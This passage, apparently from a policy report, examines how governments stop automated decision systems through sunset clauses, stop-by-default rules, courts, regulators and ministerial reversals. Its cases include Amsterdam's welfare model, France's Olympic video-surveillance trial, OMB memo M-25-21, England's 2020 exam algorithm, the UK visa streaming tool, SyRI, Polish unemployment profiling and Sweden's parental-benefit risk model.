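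The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold for flagging could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because reliably detecting even the first model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would take about 1,300 checked cases in each group.

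The two published accounts also disagree about how the city ran the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers, which left no direct comparison between the two.

### The recipients' objection and the decision to stop

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021, and they responded to its criticism by using fewer variables and leaving out age. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered scoring every applicant disproportionate because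 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that any version would have won the council over, and he may have been right. A study of benefit recipients, described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, found that safeguards such as a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. But if recipients object to profiling itself, better statistics won't remove that objection, and elected politicians need to decide whether to use profiling. Amsterdam's city council members did not hear about the pilot until March 2023, after the city had worked on the model for years, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

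After the pilot, de Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop. Use of the model on applicants had already ended in September, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the city gave up the whole project in autumn 2024, at a cost of roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

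When the city stopped using the model, caseworkers went back to choosing which applicants to investigate, and their choices were also biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Stopping was still defensible, because the model had missed both of its goals and another year of live tests would have meant more unjustified investigations. But the city has not yet dealt with the caseworkers' bias.

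### Rotterdam's model was already in use

In 2018, Rotterdam began scoring people who were already receiving welfare (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). According to Lighthouse Reports, the system used details such as people's mental health history, relationships and languages, and hundreds of people were investigated each year because of their scores. The city told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

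Rotterdam's audit office warned in April 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it later that year. In 2023, a Lighthouse Reports investigation found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The Pulitzer Center credits the suspension to this investigation, although the city had already stopped using the model.

Rotterdam used its model on residents for about three years before anyone stopped it, and Amsterdam for about three months. Stopping was also easier in Amsterdam because no department depended on the scores yet. The main difference was that Amsterdam had decided beforehand what to measure and had someone checking the results, whereas in Rotterdam an outside auditor had to raise the question.

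### Delay and false assurance

Officials often complain that boards hold up useful tools. In San Diego they argued that the reviews made it harder to apply for grants and renew contracts. If a system does recover stolen cars or get benefits to people sooner, each month of review delays that help. But the board had a 90-day limit, so it accounted for at most three of the eight months its first case took. An opponent of the 2024 changes suggested a faster procedure for urgent grants, which would have addressed the problem without exempting whole categories of technology. A city could also review low-risk tools in batches and spend its time on the few that may deprive people of money or liberty.

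The opposite complaint is that boards make poor systems look respectable. Amsterdam's model received three approvals before it failed in use. An ombudsman's report on Robodebt left out the main legal question, and the scheme's critics then had to contend with that report. Boards mostly read documents, and documents would not have revealed the swapped formulas in OxRec. The West Midlands committee could give sound advice on the violence model because it saw test results.

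A board can limit this risk by stating which version of the system it examined, which tests it saw and what it did not check. Its conditions also need deadlines. In April 2026 San Diego's board accepted 53 police technologies and expected the police to "immediately and fully" address its recommendations, but the minutes give no deadline and name nobody to check that the police do so.

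## Sunset clauses and rules that stop a system by default

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so a system that depends on the power stops if nobody acts. Within the administration, a stop-by-default rule similarly requires a system to stop unless its operator shows by a deadline that it meets certain conditions. San Diego's privacy board set its conditions for the police without a deadline.

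### Who has to win the vote

Under a sunset clause, the supporters of a system need a bill, time on the agenda and a majority to keep it, whereas under a permanent power its critics need all three to end it. Suppose the lower house of a parliament wants to keep a system, the upper house wants to end it, and a new law needs the consent of both. The system continues if the power behind it is permanent, but ends if that power has a sunset clause. A sunset clause also gives the agency more reason to measure the system's results, because it can no longer keep the system by saying nothing.

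Critics lose much of this advantage when the government can put the renewal into a larger bill that members want to pass for other reasons.

Legislatures have used sunset clauses to make regulations, programmes or whole agencies expire after a set number of years (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005, *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*). Expiry can also depend on an event instead of a date. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, sorts these conditional clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave.

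Experimental legislation allows something new for a limited time, often in a few places, so that the legislature can find out whether it works before making a permanent rule. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that governments often design these experiments too poorly for the results to be valid, and recommends borrowing methods from field experiments in the social sciences. An agency testing a fraud model, for example, could choose at random which offices use it and compare them with the rest. For some new technologies, Ranchordás suggests that legislators wait until they know more, or set safety requirements in advance through "sunrise clauses".

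A sunset clause for an automated system needs five parts:

- An end date, preferably counted from the first live use, because buying and installing the software can take up much of the period.
- Criteria that the legislature or evaluator fixes in advance, with numbers. Otherwise supporters and critics can each read the same result as proof that they were right.
- An evaluator who neither runs nor sells the system and who can demand its data.
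- A report that arrives early enough for legislators to question it before they vote.
- A rule for the data if the power lapses. The agency should stop collecting, but if it deletes everything at once, people with wrong decisions lose their evidence. The law could move the case records to an independent body, with a later deletion date.

### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France's law of 19 May 2023 for the 2024 Olympics allowed police forces and transport operators to run software on live images from security cameras and drones. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people watching them. The software alerted staff to eight types of event, such as an abandoned bag or a person on the tracks, and staff decided what to do. The software could not use facial recognition. The law limited the trial to sporting, cultural and recreational events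 at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, including the transport that served them. The power was to end on 31 March 2025, and the government had to give parliament an evaluation three months before that.

Before the trial began, the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment". The trial's design did have most of the five parts. Its evaluation committee had one group of independent members, including four members of parliament, and another from the police, the railways and other users. But the members were not formally appointed until June 2024, and they settled their evaluation protocol on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony. The government had already chosen the vendors and the technical requirements. The protocol listed indicators, such as false alerts and the number of interventions, but not the results that would justify renewal.

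The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) gives results for each type of detection. The figures below from the railway cover six events, those from RATP (the Paris metro operator) cover the Olympics, and those from the Paris police cover the Paralympics.

| Event to detect | Results |
|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | SNCF: 893 alerts, 26% false. RATP: 1,546 alerts, 21% false |
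| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Dangerous crowd density | RATP: 346 alerts, 12% false. Paris police: 401 alerts, 10% false |
| Sudden crowd movement | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned object | SNCF: 629 alerts, 67% false. RATP: 193 alerts, 78% false |
| Firearm | Cannes only: many false alerts, and some police weapons missed |
| Fire | Very poor: confused with headlights and illuminated signs |
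| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor: in Cannes, the pavement set off an alert |

Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, 102 of the railway's 270 alerts for abandoned objects were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. The railway considered only 21 relevant, or 8% of all 270. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. At the Cannes film festival it produced 37,194 alerts of all kinds, none of which required staff to send anyone. At a later Christmas market in Cannes, officers checked one suspected weapon and found a blunt sword won at the funfair.

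The metro operator judged 14 of its roughly 2,100 Olympic alerts worth passing to its control centre. The Paris police intervened once because of the software, and the railway intervened seven times over the whole trial, including the tests before the Games. These low numbers do not prove that the software was useless, because so many police officers and volunteers were on site during the Games that they would usually have seen a problem first. The software was more helpful on a large, uninhabited island near the rowing events, where patrols could not be everywhere.

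The low false-alert rates do not prove that the software was reliable, because operators rarely checked what it had missed. To count missed events, someone has to watch the same footage or stage a test, for example by leaving a bag on a platform. The committee asked for such checks several times and got only a few. Some operators had set the thresholds so high that the software hardly ever raised an alert. The metro operator, for instance, received no alerts for crowd movement during the Olympics.

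The committee found no breach of constitutional, European or French legal requirements, though it warned against letting the public grow accustomed to such surveillance. It concluded that the trial could not settle whether AI belonged in video surveillance in general, and left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

### Four more years after a weak result

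Under the law, the trial would end unless parliament renewed it. Renewal took a lot of effort and depended little on the evaluation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | The Paris police chief tells deputies that he strongly favours renewal |
| January 2025 | The evaluation committee completes its report |
| 31 March 2025 | The power expires |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension |
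| December 2025 | Deputies debate a new extension to 31 December 2027 |
| May 2026 | Senators debate a further extension with a wider scope |
| Summer 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds nearly all of the law that extends the trial to 2030 |

Supporters had put the first extension into a transport security bill. French amendments must have at least an indirect link to the original bill, and the Constitutional Council found none here, according to a submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. This rule about amendments, rather than the evaluation, stopped the trial, which then had no legal basis for at least eight months.

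The law committee of the French Sénat, the upper house, did use the trial's results, but considered them too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It saw several reasons to extend the trial. Its caution may have helped to prevent a permanent law. But ending is the default under a sunset clause, so an inconclusive trial should not need further justification to end. The senators gave up this main advantage of an end date by asking for evidence as strong for abandoning the system as for making it permanent.

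The next extension came in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. As proposed, it would have ended before the Games. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that the first trial had been too short and that an experiment should not go on forever. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), which the committee rejected, would have ended the extension a year earlier, in December 2026. In the *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), a speaker quoted doubts raised in the evaluation about crowd movements and complained that the government was still attached to the system.

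Parliament approved the extension to the end of 2027, but the government proposed another extension before the trial had finished. It did so in a broad public-order bill known as RIPOST, and the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists an article to prolong the trial and widen its scope. The article was later dropped from the bill, and the government moved an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore it with an end date of 31 December 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, wanted to keep the 2027 end date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked. Fégné, Garot and colleagues, from the Socialist group, also wanted to keep that date and argued that the results were now known.

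Parliament chose 2030 as the expiry date. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the law also allows the surveillance software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Each authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group warns that this could make the surveillance almost permanent.

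One argument for the wider trial is that a longer test in ordinary conditions could answer questions the first one left open. The evaluation committee had found the software more useful at everyday events than during the Olympics, when extra police made it largely redundant. But the government's amendment also appears to have postponed the next evaluation report by three years, because it changed 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph of the law that requires the report. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

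The first evaluation gave opponents better arguments and may have affected the length of the renewals, but little suggests that it changed what the government wanted or which detections the trial covered. A criterion set in 2023 could have made the results harder to dismiss. If the law had required at least half of the alerts for abandoned objects to be relevant, the railway's system would have clearly failed, with only 8% relevant, whatever parliament thought of the other results.

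### Memorandum M-25-21: comply or stop

The US federal government has a stop-by-default rule for AI in its own agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum gave agencies 365 days to document certain minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services, even if an official makes the final decision.

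The agency must:

- test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment;
- monitor it for problems after launch;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal;
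- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. A missing test or impact assessment is enough, even without proof that the system has harmed anyone. This could remove most of the decision delay that follows an ordinary finding. In the Dutch probation case, by contrast, nobody considered stopping the tool until the inspectorate found the swapped formulas.

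The rule has several exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can choose, where possible, whether to take part, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so the rule might not cover an income-averaging formula like Robodebt's.

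For other high-impact systems, the chief AI officer may waive a requirement, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one, but is not required to tell Congress. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

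Such waivers are necessary. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and withdrawing a reliable tool over a missing document could endanger patients. But the chief AI officer's job also includes promoting AI within the agency. Some agencies restrict waivers further. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

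### What agencies reported after the deadline

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public AI inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stopped or withdrew uses | Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to development |
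| Changed the classification | Energy no longer counted two Microsoft Copilot tools as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system |
| Listed a use with gaps | NASA had not finished monitoring protocols or an independent review for its one high-impact use. The State Department listed no appeal process for two |
| Granted a waiver | Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool |
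| Posted no update and did not reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

The rule therefore had some effect. Veterans Affairs also filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses in operation, which outsiders can check. But a use with an unfinished review and no waiver should have stopped on the deadline. NASA told the reporters that its system had the proper safeguards.

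Reclassification is harder to judge. A general office assistant such as Copilot may well not be the principal basis for any important decision, so the Energy Department could have been correcting a mistake. But an agency can also use reclassification to escape every requirement without improving the system. OMB could ask for the written reasons whenever an agency lowers a classification in the months around a deadline.

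Homeland Security's missing update matters most, because the department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by searching biometric records. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. Without an update, the public cannot tell whether a department complied or whether the default took effect.

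FedScoop found few waivers. Agencies may have needed few, or they may have seen no reason to request one when they could leave a gap in the inventory and keep the system running. Each agency judges its own compliance with the memorandum, which gives the public no enforceable rights. A stop-by-default rule would be more reliable if someone outside the agency, such as OMB or an inspector general, had to confirm by the deadline that each non-compliant use had been switched off.

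### Routine renewal and useful systems that lapse

It is hard to establish how often legislatures renew temporary powers as a matter of routine. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov noted, when presenting his own study of temporary legislation, that there was little empirical research on how it works. The French trial shows that a government can renew a power after a weak evaluation, but one case cannot show how common this is. WFD, which supports parliaments, describes the reviews before expiry as central to the effectiveness of sunset clauses in emergency laws, but finds that these reviews also run into difficulties.

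The opposite risk is that a useful system ends because legislators are busy or a bill fails for an unrelated reason. This may have happened in France in 2025. Detecting people in forbidden areas was among the software's most reliable functions, and the metro operator had halved its staff's response time to alerts. When the legal power lapsed, the operators lost this function as well as fire and fall detection, which hardly worked. The evaluation cannot show whether the loss endangered anyone.

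A law could give each function its own end date and criteria. Parliament could then renew the detection of people on railway tracks and let the detection of abandoned objects expire. The law could also allow one short extension, perhaps three months, if Parliament has not yet voted but the evaluator has confirmed that the function met its criteria. The extension must not be available when the report is late or inconclusive, because that would let an agency gain time by withholding data.

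Legislators also have to choose what happens when the system stops. If software calculates benefits, switching it off could leave people without money. A safer default would continue the payments and suspend only automated penalties and debt demands until staff can review them. Officials need to rehearse this fallback before the end date, or the lack of a safe alternative will become the strongest argument for renewing the system.

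### Counting back from the vote

Suppose a legislature allows a two-year pilot from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. The schedule is easiest to plan backwards from the end date, because the legislature must vote on renewal before the power expires, and the evaluator must stop collecting data long before the vote.

| Date | Step | Time allowed before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2028 | The power expires | None |
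| 30 November 2028 | The legislature votes | One month for signature and any constitutional review |
| 31 August 2028 | The evaluator publishes the report | Three months for hearings, a government reply and amendments |
| 30 April 2028 | Data collection ends | Four months for analysis, checking and writing |
| 30 November 2027 | The last decisions that the evaluation can fully cover | Five months for complaints and appeals |
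| 31 March 2027 | Calibration ends | Eight months of decisions to evaluate |
| 1 January 2027 | The pilot starts | Three months to adjust the software and train staff |

The evaluator has to settle the criteria and the protocol before 1 January 2027. Even if it starts on time, a two-year pilot provides only 13 months of data after calibration, and only eight months of decisions whose appeals have had time to finish. France's trial nominally lasted more than 22 months, but its first test was in March 2024, almost ten months after the law, and the report was due ten months after the test.

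Eight months may be enough to compare two groups of equal size. In the earlier example, with wrongful-flag rates of 6% and 4%, that comparison took just over six months. Eight months is too short when one group is a small minority, since the comparison in that example took 20 months. To finish it in eight, the evaluator would have to draw about 180 of the 600 cases checked each month from the minority group. Otherwise the legislature would have to allow a longer pilot.

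A longer pilot also needs a rule for stopping early. Amsterdam learned from a three-month pilot that its welfare model had missed its goals. In a longer pilot, it would have made no sense to keep using the model on applicants until the final report was due.

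## Forced stops: courts, regulators and political reversals

A rule for stopping a system early works only if someone wrote it before the system started. Most systems have no such rule, and their operators usually want to keep the systems running. A court, a regulator or a minister can still shut down a system without the operator's agreement.

### Injunctions, annulments, bans and reversals

A judge can grant an interim injunction, which halts a system until the court has heard the full case. A court can also annul the law or regulation that the system depends on. Data protection authorities can act without going to court. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them ban an organisation from using personal data in a particular way, temporarily or permanently. A minister can reverse the policy, usually under public pressure.

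| Power | Who can start it | What they must show | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim injunction | Affected people, or organisations that the court accepts as claimants | A serious legal case, and more harm from waiting than from a temporary stop | Often days or weeks. In the UK visa case, the government gave in about two months after the claim |
| Annulment of the legal basis | The same, and in some countries an ombudsman | A conflict with higher law, such as a constitution or a human rights treaty | Roughly two years in the Netherlands, two and a half in Poland |
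| Data protection ban | Anyone whose data the system uses, or the authority itself | A breach of data protection law | No ban in Sweden, but the agency stopped about six weeks after the inquiry opened |
| Minister's reversal | The minister | Nothing | Seven days after exam results in Scotland, four in England |

An injunction is the fastest legal route because the judge does not have to decide who is right. But someone has to know about the system to bring a claim, and people rarely know that a fraud model has scored them, so campaign groups bring many of these cases. In October 2024, for example, Amnesty International and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from scoring claimants by risk.

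### The exam grades of August 2020

When schools closed in the pandemic, the British governments cancelled the summer exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with pupils sitting further apart, and considered calculated grades the third-best option. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose calculated grades anyway. Ofqual then had to design the algorithm to produce them. It could refuse the minister's policy only if the policy directly contradicted its legal duties.

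Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils. The algorithm adjusted these grades to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Without the adjustment, results at A-level, the exams that decide university places, would have been 12 percentage points better than in 2019, according to AOL's *How the Government's exam results U-turn unfolded* (2020).

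Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the weakness of this method to the House of Commons Education Committee in *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Suppose 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them underperform in the exam and get a B. The algorithm aimed for the same total, so it had to give 200 pupils a B without an exam, even though all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. Taylor thought the fundamental mistake was to believe that the public would ever accept this.

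Scotland published its results first, on 4 August, with 124,564 grades lower than the teachers' estimates. A week later it reverted to those estimates. Williamson responded that day by planning a new kind of appeal in England, based on mock exams, although Ofqual warned him that this was extremely risky. English pupils received their A-level results on 13 August.

Ofqual agreed the rules for the new appeals with Williamson's department and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday afternoon. That evening Williamson telephoned to object. Ofqual's board met at around ten o'clock, and the rules were taken off the website the same night. By then Ofqual expected that 85% to 90% of candidates might get their teachers' grades through appeals, while a few would miss out because they had no suitable mock exam. On Sunday evening it decided to abandon the algorithm. The government's announcement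 on Monday, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, let pupils keep the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's.

Several things made this reversal so fast. Pupils all received their results on the same day and could compare them with each other's and with the grades their teachers had submitted, so the harm was easy to see. The teachers' grades had been ready since June, so nobody had to design a replacement. University places depended on the results, so delay could harm pupils' chances of admission. Each government that gave way also made it harder for the others to hold out. The Welsh education minister cited "decisions elsewhere" when she dropped calculated grades shortly before England did, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

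A parliamentary committee had warned on 10 July that the appeals could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. Ofqual already knew that its method could work badly for high-attaining pupils at low-performing schools, a group that one member of parliament put at about 0.2% of pupils. It had planned to encourage them to appeal after they got their results.

A-level pupils had all received their algorithm-generated grades at once, so a quick reversal could correct those grades but could not reduce the number of pupils downgraded. For younger pupils, who were due to receive their GCSE results on 20 August, the decision came in time to prevent downgrades.

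Williamson could act without proving that the algorithm was biased, and the evidence of bias was mixed. According to his department's figures, the share of grades at C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower than under the teachers' grades for pupils from poorer backgrounds, and 8.3 points lower for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the final results of different groups had changed no more than in earlier years. Both can be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils. A court would have needed months to decide whether the algorithm was biased.

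A minister who needs no proof can act within days, but can also scrap a sound system because it is unpopular. With fraud models, the greater danger is probably that a faulty system stays in use, because its errors fall on scattered people who attract little sympathy. The English reversal also caused problems, because the teachers' grades were more generous. More students qualified for university, and the government had to lift its temporary limits on student numbers. Taylor acknowledged that the episode had also disrupted the following year's candidates.

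### A visa tool withdrawn before a hearing

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. The tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions, and officials then decided each case. In early 2017 its Croydon office approved 96% of visit visa applications rated green and 49% of those rated red, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

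The red applications may have been weaker, so this gap does not prove that the colours caused refusals. But the ratings affected how officials worked. Croydon expected an official to decide 75 green applications a day or 25 red ones. Managers did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, except in general quality checks. The inspector warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

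The Home Office kept the tool for three more years. In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, went to court (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by automatically giving a red rating to applicants of certain nationalities, and that it was irrational. A nationality could get onto the list through "adverse events", which included earlier visa refusals (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*).

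Putting a country on such a list can raise its refusal rate, which then seems to justify keeping it there. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally reliable, but all those from the first country get a red rating and all those from the second get a green one. If officials trust the ratings and refuse 50% of the red applications and 4% of the green ones, the first country's refusal rate will be about 12 times the second's.

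The claimants asked for a temporary order banning the tool's use until a full review had taken place. On 3 August the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool and complete a redesign by 30 October 2020, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the Home Office rejected the allegations. No judge ruled on the temporary order or on whether the tool was lawful.

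The stop caused little disruption. On 6 August, the day it suspended the tool, the Home Office introduced a manual check of four conditions, one of them based on whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income. Applicants who met at least three went to a junior official, and the rest to a more senior one. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) found that managers had thought it was a good time to withdraw the old tool because few people were applying for visas during the pandemic. The same stop in a normal summer could have caused long queues.

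The list of nationalities returned on 30 October 2021, almost 15 months after the suspension. A minister had authorised closer scrutiny of these applicants, as the Equality Act allows. The following month the Home Office partly automated the process again. Neal, the chief inspector at the time, found that the new system appeared to comply with equality law, and that the Home Office had assessed the effect of each risk profile on equality. The lawsuit had made managers take equality more seriously. But 13 of the profiles were overdue for review. The criteria for the nationality list still included certain refusal rates, so a narrower version of the old feedback loop may remain. A judgment in 2020 could have clarified whether that is lawful.

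Inspectors found the replacement still in use in 2025, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers*. *Visas*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Malhotra, 2024), states that neither the old tool nor the new one uses AI. A power to stop only AI systems would therefore not have covered either tool.

### The end of SyRI's legal basis

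The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

In a case dating from 2018, five organisations and two individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI, its fraud-detection system. The organisations included a lawyers' committee for human rights, two privacy groups and a national council of benefit clients. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). The court found that the government's interest in finding fraud was not strong enough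 to justify the intrusion into people's privacy. The government had to stop using the system (ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*).

Because the claimants challenged the legislation, they did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which would have been difficult without access to the lists. The ruling also applied everywhere SyRI was used, whereas each successful appeal against a Robodebt demand had cancelled only one person's debt.

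But the court ruled only on SyRI. Rotterdam kept using its own welfare model into 2021, more than a year after the judgment. A judgment against one system may persuade other agencies to check theirs, but it does not require them to do so.

### Poland's twelve months of grace

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A computer calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information, including age, gender and disability. About 30% ended up in the third profile, for people facing the most serious difficulties, and in practice the job centres had little to offer them. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*. They lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later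 questioned the decision.

The data protection authority had criticised the profiling plan before it started. In spring 2016 the government surveyed the job centres. Of the 327 that answered, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed, but the government kept the system.

Meanwhile the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, though it had to go to court over part of the request. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) credits the group's campaign with persuading the national ombudsman to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. The ombudsman filed the application in December 2016 (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016).

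Eighteen months later, on 6 June 2018, the tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let a minister set the profiling rules by regulation (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). The main defect was formal, because parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system could use. The complaint that people had no separate way to appeal against their profile failed. In a separate decision, the tribunal alerted parliament and the labour ministry to gaps in the procedure that it had noticed but could not rule on.

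The government could have kept profiling by moving the rules into a statute. It explained why it abandoned profiling instead in the explanatory note to the repeal bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Besides the ruling, it cited the survey of job centres, the objections of the ombudsman and the data protection authority, and a report by the national auditor. The auditor had found that many unemployed people misunderstood the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile, and that the fixed list of help for each profile made job centres less effective. The ruling forced the government to act by a deadline, and the other evidence helped persuade it to drop the system rather than repair it.

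The tribunal had postponed the effect of its ruling until 12 months after publication. The repeal took effect on 14 June 2019, the last possible day, so for another year job centres could apply rules the tribunal had found unconstitutional. A delay gives parliament time to legislate and staff time to revise people's plans, but a year seems long for an act that fills two pages and mostly deletes provisions. The postponement also did not protect people in the third profile, whom parliament could have given access to all forms of help while it worked on the rest.

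People who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed for 120 days the first time, 180 the second and 270 after that. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia i instytucjach rynku pracy* (2019), the repeal act, left exclusions already running unchanged. The government argued that ending them early would be unfair to people who had served the full period.

### How Sweden's risk profile ended

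Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate for fraud. The benefit compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* dates the system to 2013.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | An inspectorate finds that the algorithm does not treat applicants equally. The agency rejects the analysis |
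| 2020 | The agency's own data protection officer questions whether the profiling is legal |
| November 2024 | Journalists report that the system wrongly flags some groups more often |
| 19 June 2025 | The data protection authority, IMY, opens an inquiry |
| Around the end of July 2025 | The agency stops using the system |
| 5 September 2025 | The agency tells IMY that it has stopped |
| 18 November 2025 | IMY closes the case |

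The journalists' findings, published by Lighthouse Reports (2024) with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, concerned women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. The agency insisted it complied fully with Swedish law. It continued for another eight months and stopped about six weeks after IMY's first letter.

The inspectorate's conclusions in 2018 were advice that the agency could dismiss, but IMY had the power to ban the practice. IMY did not have to use that power. It sent questions about how the agency selected people for checks and used their data (IMY, 2025). To answer them, the agency would have had to defend a practice that its own data protection officer had doubted.

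The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped for a different reason, to assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. It said it had no plans to bring the system back because employers now supplied data on absences. The timing suggests that the inquiry influenced the decision, but the evidence is not conclusive. As with the exam grades, a replacement was available, which made stopping easier.

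In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY saw no reason to investigate further because the agency had stopped the processing and did not plan to resume it. IMY did not decide whether the system had been lawful, so parents whom the agency investigated because of a score have no ruling to rely on. The decision also leaves open whether similar scoring would be lawful for another benefit.

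Sweden's national auditor has since examined how seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. Riksrevisionen (2026) found that they mainly reacted to events and did too little to identify risks in advance. The government agreed and asked the equality ombudsman to support the agencies. It also declared the auditor's report fully dealt with, which leaves others to check whether the support makes any difference.

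### Disruption and missing precedents

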